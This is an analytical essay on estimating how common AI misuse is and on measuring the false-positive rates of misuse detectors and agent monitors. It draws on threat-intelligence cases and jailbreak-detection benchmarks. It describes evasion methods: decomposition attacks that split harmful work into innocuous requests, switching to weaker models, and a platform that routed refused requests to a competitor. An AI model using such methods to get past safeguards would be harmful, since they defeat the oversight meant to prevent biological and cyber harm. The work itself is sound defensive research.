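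One of the four counts as a misuser if misuse is defined by stated intent, two if it is defined by material help, and at least three if it is defined by rule-breaking. The definition also determines which flags are false. Flagging the scientist is a true positive for a provider that counts rule-breaking and a false positive for one that counts harm.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) score accounts that Anthropic has banned for cyber misuse by adding separate scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. They use a case like the beginner's to explain this method. Multiplying the scores, as traditional risk formulas do, would give a zero both to the beginner, who lacks intent, and to a criminal who had built malware but had no known victim yet. People who label conversations for a detector must also decide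 whether misuse requires intent, help and damage together or only one of them. Requiring all three gives a lower base rate.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and projects

The misuse rate also depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows the difference for signs of mental distress, which are not misuse but raise the same counting problem. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user rates are five to seven times higher because one message is enough to count a user, while all of that user's other messages add to the message total. For a decomposition attack, the rate per message could be zero, because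 no single message has to count as misuse.

An account doesn't always correspond to one person or project either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who built malware and phishing pages through free accounts in 16 organizations with one operator each. The actor broke the work into individually harmless web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent against the fragmented work. An estimate of how often misuse happens could count this case as one campaign, at least 16 accounts, or a long series of mostly innocent-looking conversations.

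The same report also describes a single account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. If one of them were an attacker, counting by account would treat them all as misusers. A provider needs a base rate measured in the same unit it acts on, whether it flags conversations or bans accounts.

### Five biology cases

The biology part of Anthropic's report shows how much the definition of misuse matters. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons, but it does not assert that they intended harm. It calls them working scientists and withholds the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable or novel, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

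In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case including transmissibility, immune evasion and virulence in live animals. Anthropic investigated because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The same research could help develop vaccines and treatments.

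The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through US infrastructure, and its developer built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic considers the fallback evidence of deliberate evasion. The developer told Claude it was a remedy for over-refusal, which could also be true, given how often Claude models refused harmless requests in Weidener and colleagues' tests. Later documents from the project described the changes to the virus as losses of function, although the grant application had sought gains. That could be a disguise or an accurate account of different experiments.

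Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about highly pathogenic bird flu and planned to introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people, so a version that did would be very dangerous. Knowing the mutations could also help health agencies recognize such a strain early if it arose naturally. The researcher worked at a credible institution, and the plan was at an early stage. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.

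The third case concerns orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The applicants proposed working with live viruses at a state-associated laboratory to identify genes that shut down an immune defence and confirm that deleting one weakens the virus in mice. The classifiers did not block the request because its explicit goal was to weaken the virus. Anthropic worries that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the genes' function.

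The remaining two cases involve toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimizing them, with the stated goal of developing new painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the peptides act on targets involved in paralysis, the harmful ones derive from toxins under export control, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. Another researcher redesigned several toxins for a national programme, largely in a therapeutic context, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. That instruction is the most suspicious detail in either case, although scientists may also hold back details of unpublished work. Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and so intentionally let most of both projects through.

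None of the five cases includes a stated harmful aim, so a provider that counts stated intent would record no misuse. A provider that counts violations would record all five, because each involved evading Anthropic's regional rules. A provider that counts material help towards harm could not reach a firm count, because nobody outside the projects knows what the research was for.

### Evading access rules and intending harm

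In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, which didn't require it to determine the users' purpose. Evasion alone is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because a scientist in a blocked country can't use Claude without a reseller, a disguised connection or something similar, whether they work on vaccines or weapons. Among users in that country, the likelihood ratio of evasion is therefore close to 1. Rerouting refused requests or hiding a toxin's identity is somewhat better evidence, because an honest scientist has less need to do either.

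Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The count of 35 is not a base rate, because it has no denominator and comes from traffic that Anthropic had reason to search. Even in this traffic, a detector that flagged every project associated with these institutions would have flagged mostly ordinary science.

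Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought that conclusion would be a leap. The pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A conversation with a chatbot may contain little of this information.

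Koblentz accepted that evading access controls could indicate a wish for secrecy, but said scientists could also do it to get the most powerful tools for their careers. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the cases were "compatible with legitimate researchers circumventing geoblocks". These criticisms are strongest on evasion and military affiliation, and weaker on the chikungunya and bird-flu projects, where Anthropic objected to the planned changes as well as to the choice of virus.

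Two experts who reviewed the report before its release drew more alarming conclusions than Anthropic did. Volz, in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, on "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence of bad actors covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponize the chikungunya research, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution is concerning.

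Anthropic's argument doesn't require the scientists to be malicious. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so a scientist's good intentions don't show what a project is for. However, ordinary virology also produces transcripts with no sign of malice, so the absence of malice isn't evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic said it erred on the side of caution because missing a real case could have severe consequences. That is a reason to act on a low probability, but it doesn't make the probability higher. Anthropic would rather restrict such capabilities to users it has vetted.

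Labels can also change when other people retell a case. In Gounder's summary, the orthopoxvirus applicant alters viruses so they better evade the immune system, whereas in Anthropic's description the applicant deletes a gene to weaken them. Someone who labelled the case from the summary alone would probably call it misuse.

### Auditing a sample of conversations

The most direct way to estimate the base rate of misuse is to have people count the cases in a random sample of conversations. If misuse is rare, the sample has to be very large. For example, if 1 in 100,000 conversations involves misuse, reviewers would need to read a million to find about ten cases.

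A smaller audit can still set an upper limit. If *n* random conversations contain no misuse, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/*n* the chance of finding nothing, (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, is about 5%. If an audit of 10,000 conversations finds no misuse, the limit is 0.03%, so a provider with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to about 3,000 with misuse each day. Reviewing the 10,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take one person about 208 eight-hour days.

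Reviewers can do better by reading more of the conversations that a detector scores highly and weighting each finding by the number of conversations it represents. In the ten-million example, Detector A flags 100,089 conversations a day, of which 90 are misuse. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the flagged conversations should find about nine cases, each representing about ten, which gives the correct total of 90. The estimate could vary by chance from about 40 to 170, but a random audit of 10,000 from all conversations would probably find no misuse.

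Misuse is hard to measure among the 9.9 million conversations that the detector passed, because only ten of them are misuse. Reviewers who read 10,000 of them will almost certainly find no misuse. If they find one case, it counts as about 990 and outweighs the rest of the estimate. The weighted audit therefore measures fairly well how much misuse the detector catches, but reveals very little about how much it misses. Reading extra conversations from just below the threshold helps if the missed cases score higher than ordinary traffic, but a carefully divided decomposition attack might not.

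Either kind of audit also depends on reviewers being able to tell misuse from benign use. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, and reviewers mistake one benign conversation in 1,000 for an attack, the estimate from a random audit will be about 100 times the true rate.

### Correcting the flag rate

Estimating the base rate from the share of conversations that a detector flags is cheaper. Epidemiologists have the same task when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and one method they use is the Rogan-Gladen correction. The share flagged, *p*, is the denominator of the formula for precision, with base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

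p = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (d − f)

The numerator removes the flags expected if there were no misuse, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed misuse. Suppose a detector flags 1.0% of conversations and has a detection rate of 90% and a specificity of 99.1%, so its false-positive rate is 0.9%. The estimated base rate is 0.1% divided by 89.1%, or about 0.11%. If the specificity is instead 99.0%, false positives account for every flag and the estimate is zero. The table keeps the flag rate and the detection rate fixed.

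| Specificity | False-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.56% |
| 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.11% |
| 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 98.9% | 1.1% | −0.11% |

A negative rate is impossible, so a result like the last one means an input is wrong or chance has affected the flag rate. The detection rate affects the estimate much less. With specificity at 99.1%, lowering the detection rate to 60% would raise the estimate only from 0.11% to 0.17%.

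Few developers could tell a specificity of 99.1% from one of 99.0%. If they measured a false-positive rate of 0.9% on 10,000 benign conversations, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.19 percentage points either way, and the result would be compatible with a base rate anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. Cutting the margin to 0.01 points would take about 3.4 million conversations known to be benign. Detector A would flag 1.00089% of traffic with the 100 daily cases of misuse and 1% of traffic with none, and no realistic test could measure its false-positive rate precisely enough to reveal that difference.

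### A correction on UK police logs

The method is more practical for events that are merely uncommon. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model found at least some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents.

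Relins and Birks then reviewed 250 passages by hand. They weighted the sample toward passages with positive or uncertain labels and drew at random within each group. The model had marked 34 of the passages as strong evidence of substance misuse, but the reviewers downgraded 13 and rejected another 5. The model sometimes treated a single instance of drug use as a lasting problem, or confused drugs with alcohol.

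The researchers used the review to estimate how often each of the model's labels should change to another, and relabelled all the passages at those rates instead of applying the Rogan-Gladen formula. They repeated this 10,000 times, resampling the reviewed passages each time, to see how much the result varied. The estimate for substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. The estimate for homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, after the review showed that the model had been counting people who were merely in a hotel or hospital. The error rates come from the same records as the estimate, which is a strength because error rates from a laboratory test may not hold in live traffic.

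The interval for substance misuse is probably too narrow. The reviewers found no missed cases among the 166 passages the model had cleared, and resampling zero misses always gives zero misses. But by the 3/*n* rule, the true miss rate could still be nearly 2%. An error of that size could matter even at a prevalence of 5%, and it would be far larger than the prevalence of something that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

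Police control-room staff had attached a drug marker to only 34 of the incidents, or 1.1%. The rate from the same logs is therefore 1.1% using the staff's markers, 5.0% using the corrected estimate and 12.8% using the model's raw output. Relins and Birks did not treat the markers as ground truth, because staff apply them unevenly and sometimes seem to rely on information outside the log. They concluded that it is possible to make defensible estimates for a whole population but that errors about individuals remain frequent. A provider could likewise know roughly how much misuse occurs on its service without knowing which users are responsible.

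### Published prevalence figures and ban counts

OpenAI's mental-health figures are prevalence estimates in that they are shares of weekly users or messages. OpenAI calls them its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. It also says that its system must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, but it gives no error rates with the figures. If the 0.07% for psychosis and mania were an uncorrected flag rate, a false-positive rate of only 0.035% would mean that half the flags were false. The figures show that a provider can publish rates for rare and sensitive events, but they can't be used as a rate of misuse.

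Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts. It released figures for the second half of 2024 in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and for the first half of 2025 in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It released the next set in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and the latest in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
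|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic bans accounts on a very large scale, and the number of bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't show that misuse rose as much. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts in use, so readers can't convert the counts into rates. It also doesn't break the bans down by reason. It tells banned users that the reasons can include creating an account from an unsupported location, violating the terms of service, and repeatedly breaking the usage policy, so the total may include many people who only wanted to use Claude from an unsupported country. Someone who opens a new account after each ban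 also adds to the count every time.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its ban decisions in six months. This count doesn't give a false-positive rate, which would need the number of benign accounts as its denominator. It also doesn't give the precision of the bans, because only about 3% to 5% of bans led to an appeal and the people who appealed may differ from those who didn't.

Guru and colleagues studied far fewer accounts in much more detail. They analysed 832 that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting accounts with enough information to classify the techniques. About 69% of the actors sought help developing capabilities such as malware, while 6.5% used the model to move through a network after a break-in. The sample is useful for deciding what a detector should look for, but it can't be used to estimate how common cyber misuse is, because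 it contains no benign accounts and leaves out banned accounts with too little information to classify.

### Why the base rate changes

A provider with several products needs a base rate for each. In the same study, 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the share of Claude Code users who were attackers also depends on how many people use it. Its rate of cyber misuse would be twice the average for Anthropic's products if it had 40% of all accounts, and slightly below average if it had 90%.

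Restricting a detector to one domain can raise the base rate sharply. Suppose that 50,000 of the ten million daily conversations in the example concern biology, including 20 of the 100 harmful ones. The base rate among the biology conversations is then 1 in 2,500, and detector A's precision rises from 0.09% to about 3.5% if its error rates stay the same. They probably wouldn't, because these conversations also include those of virologists and toxicologists whose work resembles misuse.

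Attackers also switch models in response to safeguards. The bird-flu researcher used Anthropic's weaker models because the stronger ones blocked the work, which lowers the rate of such requests on the stronger models and raises it on the weaker ones. The chikungunya platform redirected biology requests to other companies' models, so Anthropic would have seen fewer of them even if the researchers were making as many as before.

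A trend can also reflect a change in the detector. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of their actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A provider can separate changes in misuse from changes in detection by running the old detector alongside the new one for a while, or by periodically repeating the same audit with the same definition of misuse. Without such checks, a fall in flags may mean only that attackers have learned to split their questions into smaller parts.

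## Measuring the false-positive rate on realistic conversations

The false-positive rates for detectors A, B and C are invented. A developer can measure a real detector's rate by running it on benign conversations and calculating the share it flags, but the result depends heavily on which conversations the developer picks. At the same threshold, one detector flagged 9% of the conversations in one benign set and 91% in another.

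A careful developer collects benign conversations from real use and matches them to the attacks in length and topic. They then add benign look-alikes that practitioners wrote or supplied, freeze the threshold, and run the detector on traffic not used to build or tune it. Skipping any of these steps can make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

### Matching length and topic

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tests detectors on CoSafe, a public collection in which all 750 gradual attacks have three user messages and all 1,050 other conversations have one. A program that only counted messages would separate the two groups perfectly. One of the detectors had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection. It takes a weighted average of three warning signs: how far the conversation has moved from its opening, how much it has disclosed about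 particular people or organizations, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer.

The researchers then compared the same 750 attacks with 132 benign conversations that also had three user messages. The AUROC fell to 0.083, which means the detector nearly always gave the benign conversation the higher score. Ordinary people often change the subject, and the detector scored this as drift towards something harmful.

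Length also matters because a longer conversation gives a detector more chances to err. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes a tool that marks individual messages as evidence of harm. The tool wrongly marked 19.8% of 3,683 benign user messages, in conversations with about six user messages each. If its errors were independent, it would mark at least one message in about 36% of conversations with two user messages and 73% of those with six. Errors within a conversation probably cluster, so the real difference is likely to be smaller, but a test on short conversations would still understate the false-positive rate for longer ones.

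Matching topics is difficult. Mishra and colleagues generated attacks of eight user messages and gave each a benign twin on a similar topic. In one type of attack, the user gathers facts about a private person. These attacks used fictional names, while their twins were about historical figures such as Marie Curie. The name-recognition software found more names in the twins, so the weighted average usually scored them above the attacks (AUROC 0.159). This mismatch made the detector look worse, but a mismatch could as easily have made it look better.

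### Look-alikes from people who do the work

A test set can match the attacks in length and topic but still include no users like the toxicologist or the penetration tester. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% on ordinary dialogue between people. Its researchers also wrote 76 harmless conversations that begin as scams often do, such as with a message from a recruiter or a text to a wrong number. The system flagged 5 of these, or 6.6%, and did worst on wrong-number conversations that continued. The paper's description of 6.6% as a realistic upper bound for real use is optimistic, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%.

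Detectors have higher false-positive rates on benign conversations that more closely resemble attacks. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, a detector that judges the whole conversation flagged 120 of 587 difficult benign conversations (20.4%) in a stress test. A simpler detector that relies on surface cues flagged 84.4% of benign conversations that shared much of their wording with an attack, compared with 24.8% of a benign group controlled for scenario.

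Developers who write their own benign conversations that resemble misuse are testing the detector on how they imagine a novelist would use the chatbot. Real practitioners do things a developer wouldn't think of, and they know why they asked each question, so their labels are better than a reviewer's guess. A security firm could donate transcripts with its clients' consent, and a novelist could spend a month working on a real chapter with the chatbot. The volunteers will probably leave out their most sensitive conversations, which may be the ones a detector is most likely to flag.

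The developer should put all of one person's conversations in either the tuning set or the test set. If half of a novelist's chats go into the training data, the detector may learn not to flag that particular novel. Templates cause a similar problem. Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, that had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out conversations built from the same templates as its training data. When they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the templates, retrained the network and repeated the test, the AUROC fell to 0.829. They attribute the drop to CRA-Net having memorized the original phrasing.

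### 183 synthetic conversations and 2,000 real ones

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of benign conversations matters. Its detector uses a model's gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. The detector adds "Sure" as the reply to the user's text, computes the gradient for that reply, and compares it with the average gradient for a set of known harmful requests. The closer the two directions are, the higher the score. One version scores every run of three consecutive user messages and keeps the highest score, and another scores all the user messages together.

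The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The researchers used two benign sets. One was synthetic and contained 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The other contained 2,000 conversations sampled from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and matched to the attacks in length. The researchers chose a threshold for each version on the synthetic set and applied it unchanged to the WildChat set.

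| What the detector scores | Benign set | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three messages at a time | Synthetic | 0.984 | 8.7% |
| Three messages at a time | WildChat | 0.761 | 90.9% |
| All messages together | Synthetic | 0.978 | 15.3% |
| All messages together | WildChat | 0.738 | 90.7% |

The synthetic conversations made the detector look more accurate than it was, partly because they contained no anger, role-play, blunt technical questions or discussion of sensitive policies, all of which occur in real conversations. Even a detector that could only distinguish jailbreaks from recipe requests would have done well on them.

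The synthetic conversations were also short. Most had two user messages, while 1,260 of the WildChat conversations had more than three. The difference in length probably doesn't explain the fall in AUROC, because the three-message version of the detector had a higher AUROC on conversations with seven or more user messages (0.837) than on the whole WildChat set. But it may have contributed to the false flags, because the detector keeps the highest score from any run of three messages, and a longer conversation contains more of these runs.

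The researchers made matters worse by choosing the threshold with the best F1 on a set in which about 75% of conversations were attacks. F1 penalizes a missed attack and a false flag equally. Since 1% of the attacks was about five conversations and 1% of the benign set was about two, a low threshold that flagged many benign conversations could still get a good F1.

Choosing a new threshold on WildChat itself removes most of the false flags, but the detector then misses many attacks. With the false-positive rate held to 10%, the three-message version caught 40% of the attacks, and the best version, which scored each message separately, caught 51%.

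Sheta and colleagues checked the WildChat sample by hand and found that some of the conversations labelled benign contained jailbreak templates or other adversarial-looking text. They left these in because real traffic contains them too. A few mislabelled conversations can't account for about 1,817 flags in 2,000, but they would matter much more when measuring a good detector. If 1 in 200 of the supposedly benign conversations were an attack, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

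The threshold did not carry over to another model either. On Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold from Llama and the synthetic set flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on how many messages the detector scored at once. Sheta and colleagues advise developers to tune the threshold for each model on benign traffic from the service where they will use the detector.

### A thousand ShareGPT conversations

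Mishra and colleagues tested their detectors on about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. Each conversation had 2 to 16 user messages. The detectors were the weighted average, CRA-Net, and CRA-Net DA, a variant trained to ignore differences between types of attack. The researchers set each threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a validation sample of their own benchmark, using either the original or the rephrased wording.

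According to the paper's text, the false-positive rates ranged from 0.000 to 0.200, but the results table gives different values for two of the six combinations.

| Detector | Wording used to set the threshold | Rate in the text | Rate in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Original | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weighted average | Rephrased | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CRA-Net | Original | 0.116 | 0.000 |
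| CRA-Net | Rephrased | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| CRA-Net DA | Original | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| CRA-Net DA | Rephrased | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Other thresholds produced far higher false-positive rates. The weighted average flagged all 120 ShareGPT conversations in an earlier sample when it used a threshold from CoSafe. After the researchers expanded their benchmark from three types of attack to five and reset the thresholds, CRA-Net flagged 80% of ShareGPT conversations and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them.

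They then chose thresholds using the same ShareGPT conversations, much as Sheta and colleagues recommend. With its new threshold, CRA-Net DA produced no false flags and caught every attack in the test set, and they present this result as ready for deployment. But a threshold set just above the highest benign score cannot produce false flags in that sample, so measuring the false-positive rate would require a fresh sample.

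The margin is also tiny. CRA-Net DA flagged every ShareGPT conversation at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492, so all the scores must lie within 0.016 of each other. A slight change in the traffic could make the detector flag everybody instead of nobody. The paper reports a detection rate of 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks in the same conversations, so the two rates must come from different data or versions of the detector, unless one is wrong.

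The researchers had also removed ShareGPT conversations that contained unsafe keywords. This keeps some real attacks out of the benign set, but it probably also removes novelists asking about poison and students asking about malware. So even a correct rate of zero would apply mainly to users whose conversations are unlikely to trigger a detector. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a way of adding up scores over a conversation, reports a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 10,066 benign conversations. Its 121 false flags came from WildChat users who were role-playing, writing fiction or discussing what AI can do.

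### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared their 582 harmful decompositions with 583 benign ones. In both groups, a user gives an AI agent a series of small requests, and the agent carries them out with tools such as web search and email. One model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools. The harmful conversations average 30 messages and the benign ones 28.

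The benchmark also scores the timing of the first flag. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes between when the agent commits to something harmful and when it carries out the attacker's final goal. In one 72-message conversation, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags this conversation at message 14 or message 71 gets no credit.

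The table shows four monitors that use Gemma. Each of the last two columns uses the threshold that gave the best result with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The evaluation included a harder set of attacks with benign requests mixed in.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Attacks first flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
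| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model call picked out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Nearly all of the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 flagged preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Catching an attacker at this stage may be useful, but a monitor that flags preparation is also likely to flag penetration testers, who draft phishing messages to test whether their clients' employees will click.

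The benign conversations resemble attacks only partly, at best. Pramod and colleagues describe them as ordinary multi-step tasks with the same structure as the attacks. They often open with the same kind of research as the harmful conversations they are paired with, so they are better matched than Gemini's chats about cooking. But a tester's conversation keeps resembling an attack well after the opening, and nothing in the description suggests that practitioners supplied any of the tasks.

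Another part of the benchmark suggests how the monitors might treat benign conversations that closely resemble attacks. The researchers copied 548 of the attacks up to the agent's first harmful commitment and ended each copy with a refusal. They count these copies as benign because the agent never did any harm. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the ordinary benign conversations, the monitor of overall intent flagged 95% of the copies and the monitor of the agent's latest action flagged 47%. The user in each copy was still an attacker, so a provider that defines misuse by intent would call these flags correct. But the monitors could flag honest users at similar rates if their questions followed the same course.

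At a false-positive rate of 10%, even with the monitor that caught 96% of attacks, only about one in 10,500 flags would be correct for the imaginary provider with 10 million conversations a day. If each flag took ten minutes to review, the provider would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. A benign user who had ten conversations would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

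The provider could not solve this by raising the threshold. Some research on monitoring AI agents limits the false-positive rate to 2%. At that limit, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type tested with Gemma had no usable threshold. Too many benign conversations received the highest possible score, so any threshold that flagged anything also flagged them.

The researchers chose the thresholds behind these results on the same benign conversations they used to measure false positives, and they acknowledge that this is optimistic about timing. As a check, they set each threshold on 58 benign conversations, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%, and tested it unchanged on the other 525. Across twelve combinations of monitor and model, the actual rate ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%. The monitor with the 1.3% rate caught only 54% of attacks, compared with 86% when the researchers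 could choose its threshold afterwards. Ten percent of 58 is about six conversations, so a few unusual ones can shift the threshold a lot.

### How many benign conversations a test needs

The 3/*n* limit for audits that find no misuse, often called the rule of three, also applies to tests that find no false flags. If a detector flags none of 1,000 benign conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would be about 30,000 false flags a day for the provider with 10 million daily conversations.

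| Benign conversations tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False flags a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 benign conversations with no false flags. If there is one false flag, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 470,000 conversations to support the same claim. Even a detector that meets the target can easily fail a test of the minimum size. With a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the target rate, it would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false flag in 300,000 conversations.

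Small groups of look-alikes have the same problem. The scam detector raised no false alarms in nine conversations with recruiters, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble the traffic where the provider will use the detector. A developer learns less from ten conversations by one novelist than from one conversation each by ten novelists. The 20.4% rate in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* has a 95% interval of 15.8% to 25.3%, whereas 587 unrelated conversations would give roughly 17% to 24%. One would expect the wider interval if many of the conversations came from the same sources. A sample of any size can also mislead if it leaves out the people the detector flags most.

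### When one group gets most of the false flags

Suppose 1% of a service's users are security professionals, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of them but 0.05% of everyone else. The table shows the result for a million benign users.

| Group | Users | Wrongly flagged | Share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 495 | 20% |
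| All users | 1,000,000 | 2,495 | 100% |

The overall false-positive rate is 0.25%, but one in five security professionals gets a false flag. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen users would include about ten security professionals and produce two or three false flags in total. The developer would probably report a rate of about 0.25% and might not notice that most of the flagged people did the same job.

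The overall rate also depends on who uses the product. On a security tool where half the users were professionals, the same detector at the same threshold would have a false-positive rate of about 10%. A rate measured on a general chatbot could therefore be too low by a factor of 40 for a specialist product from the same company.

The developer needs a separate sample from each group that is likely to look suspicious. With 400 security professionals, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 20% would be about four percentage points either way. The developer can combine the groups' rates in proportion to their share of users. The breakdown by group also shows where improvements would help most. Halving the rate for security professionals would cut the overall rate from 0.25% to 0.15%, while halving it for everyone else would cut it only to 0.22%.

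Providers often don't know which of their users are security professionals. They can estimate how many there are from surveys or from the topics users discuss, but an estimate based on topics will miss testers who ask mainly about ordinary programming and will include students who are only curious.

### Auditing real traffic without reading most of it

No developer can get 300,000 conversations from volunteers, so a test of that size has to use real traffic, most of which is private. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false positives as an ethical question. A provider that read hundreds of thousands of chats to check its monitor would add to that surveillance.

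A provider can put an upper limit on the false-positive rate without reading any conversations. The share of traffic that a detector flags includes both true and false flags, so when misuse is rare, the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than that share. Detector A's flag rate of 1.00089%, for example, is very close to its false-positive rate of 1%. To measure a new detector's flag rate, the provider can run it without acting on its flags and store only the scores.

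The only step that requires people to read conversations is estimating how many flags are correct, and a sample of flagged conversations is enough for that. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations, with identifying details removed, and find no misuse, the precision is probably below 1%. They don't need to read unflagged conversations, which can't be false positives, but the provider then learns nothing about missed attacks.

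Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, limits human reading further. Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can then read these descriptions, such as people asking for help with web development, instead of the conversations.

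Anthropic used Clio to look for errors by its own misuse classifiers and found that they sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, because résumés contain personal information. The classifiers also flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics and misclassified some programming questions about security, networking and web scraping as hacking. Few developers would think to include résumés and combat statistics in a test set.

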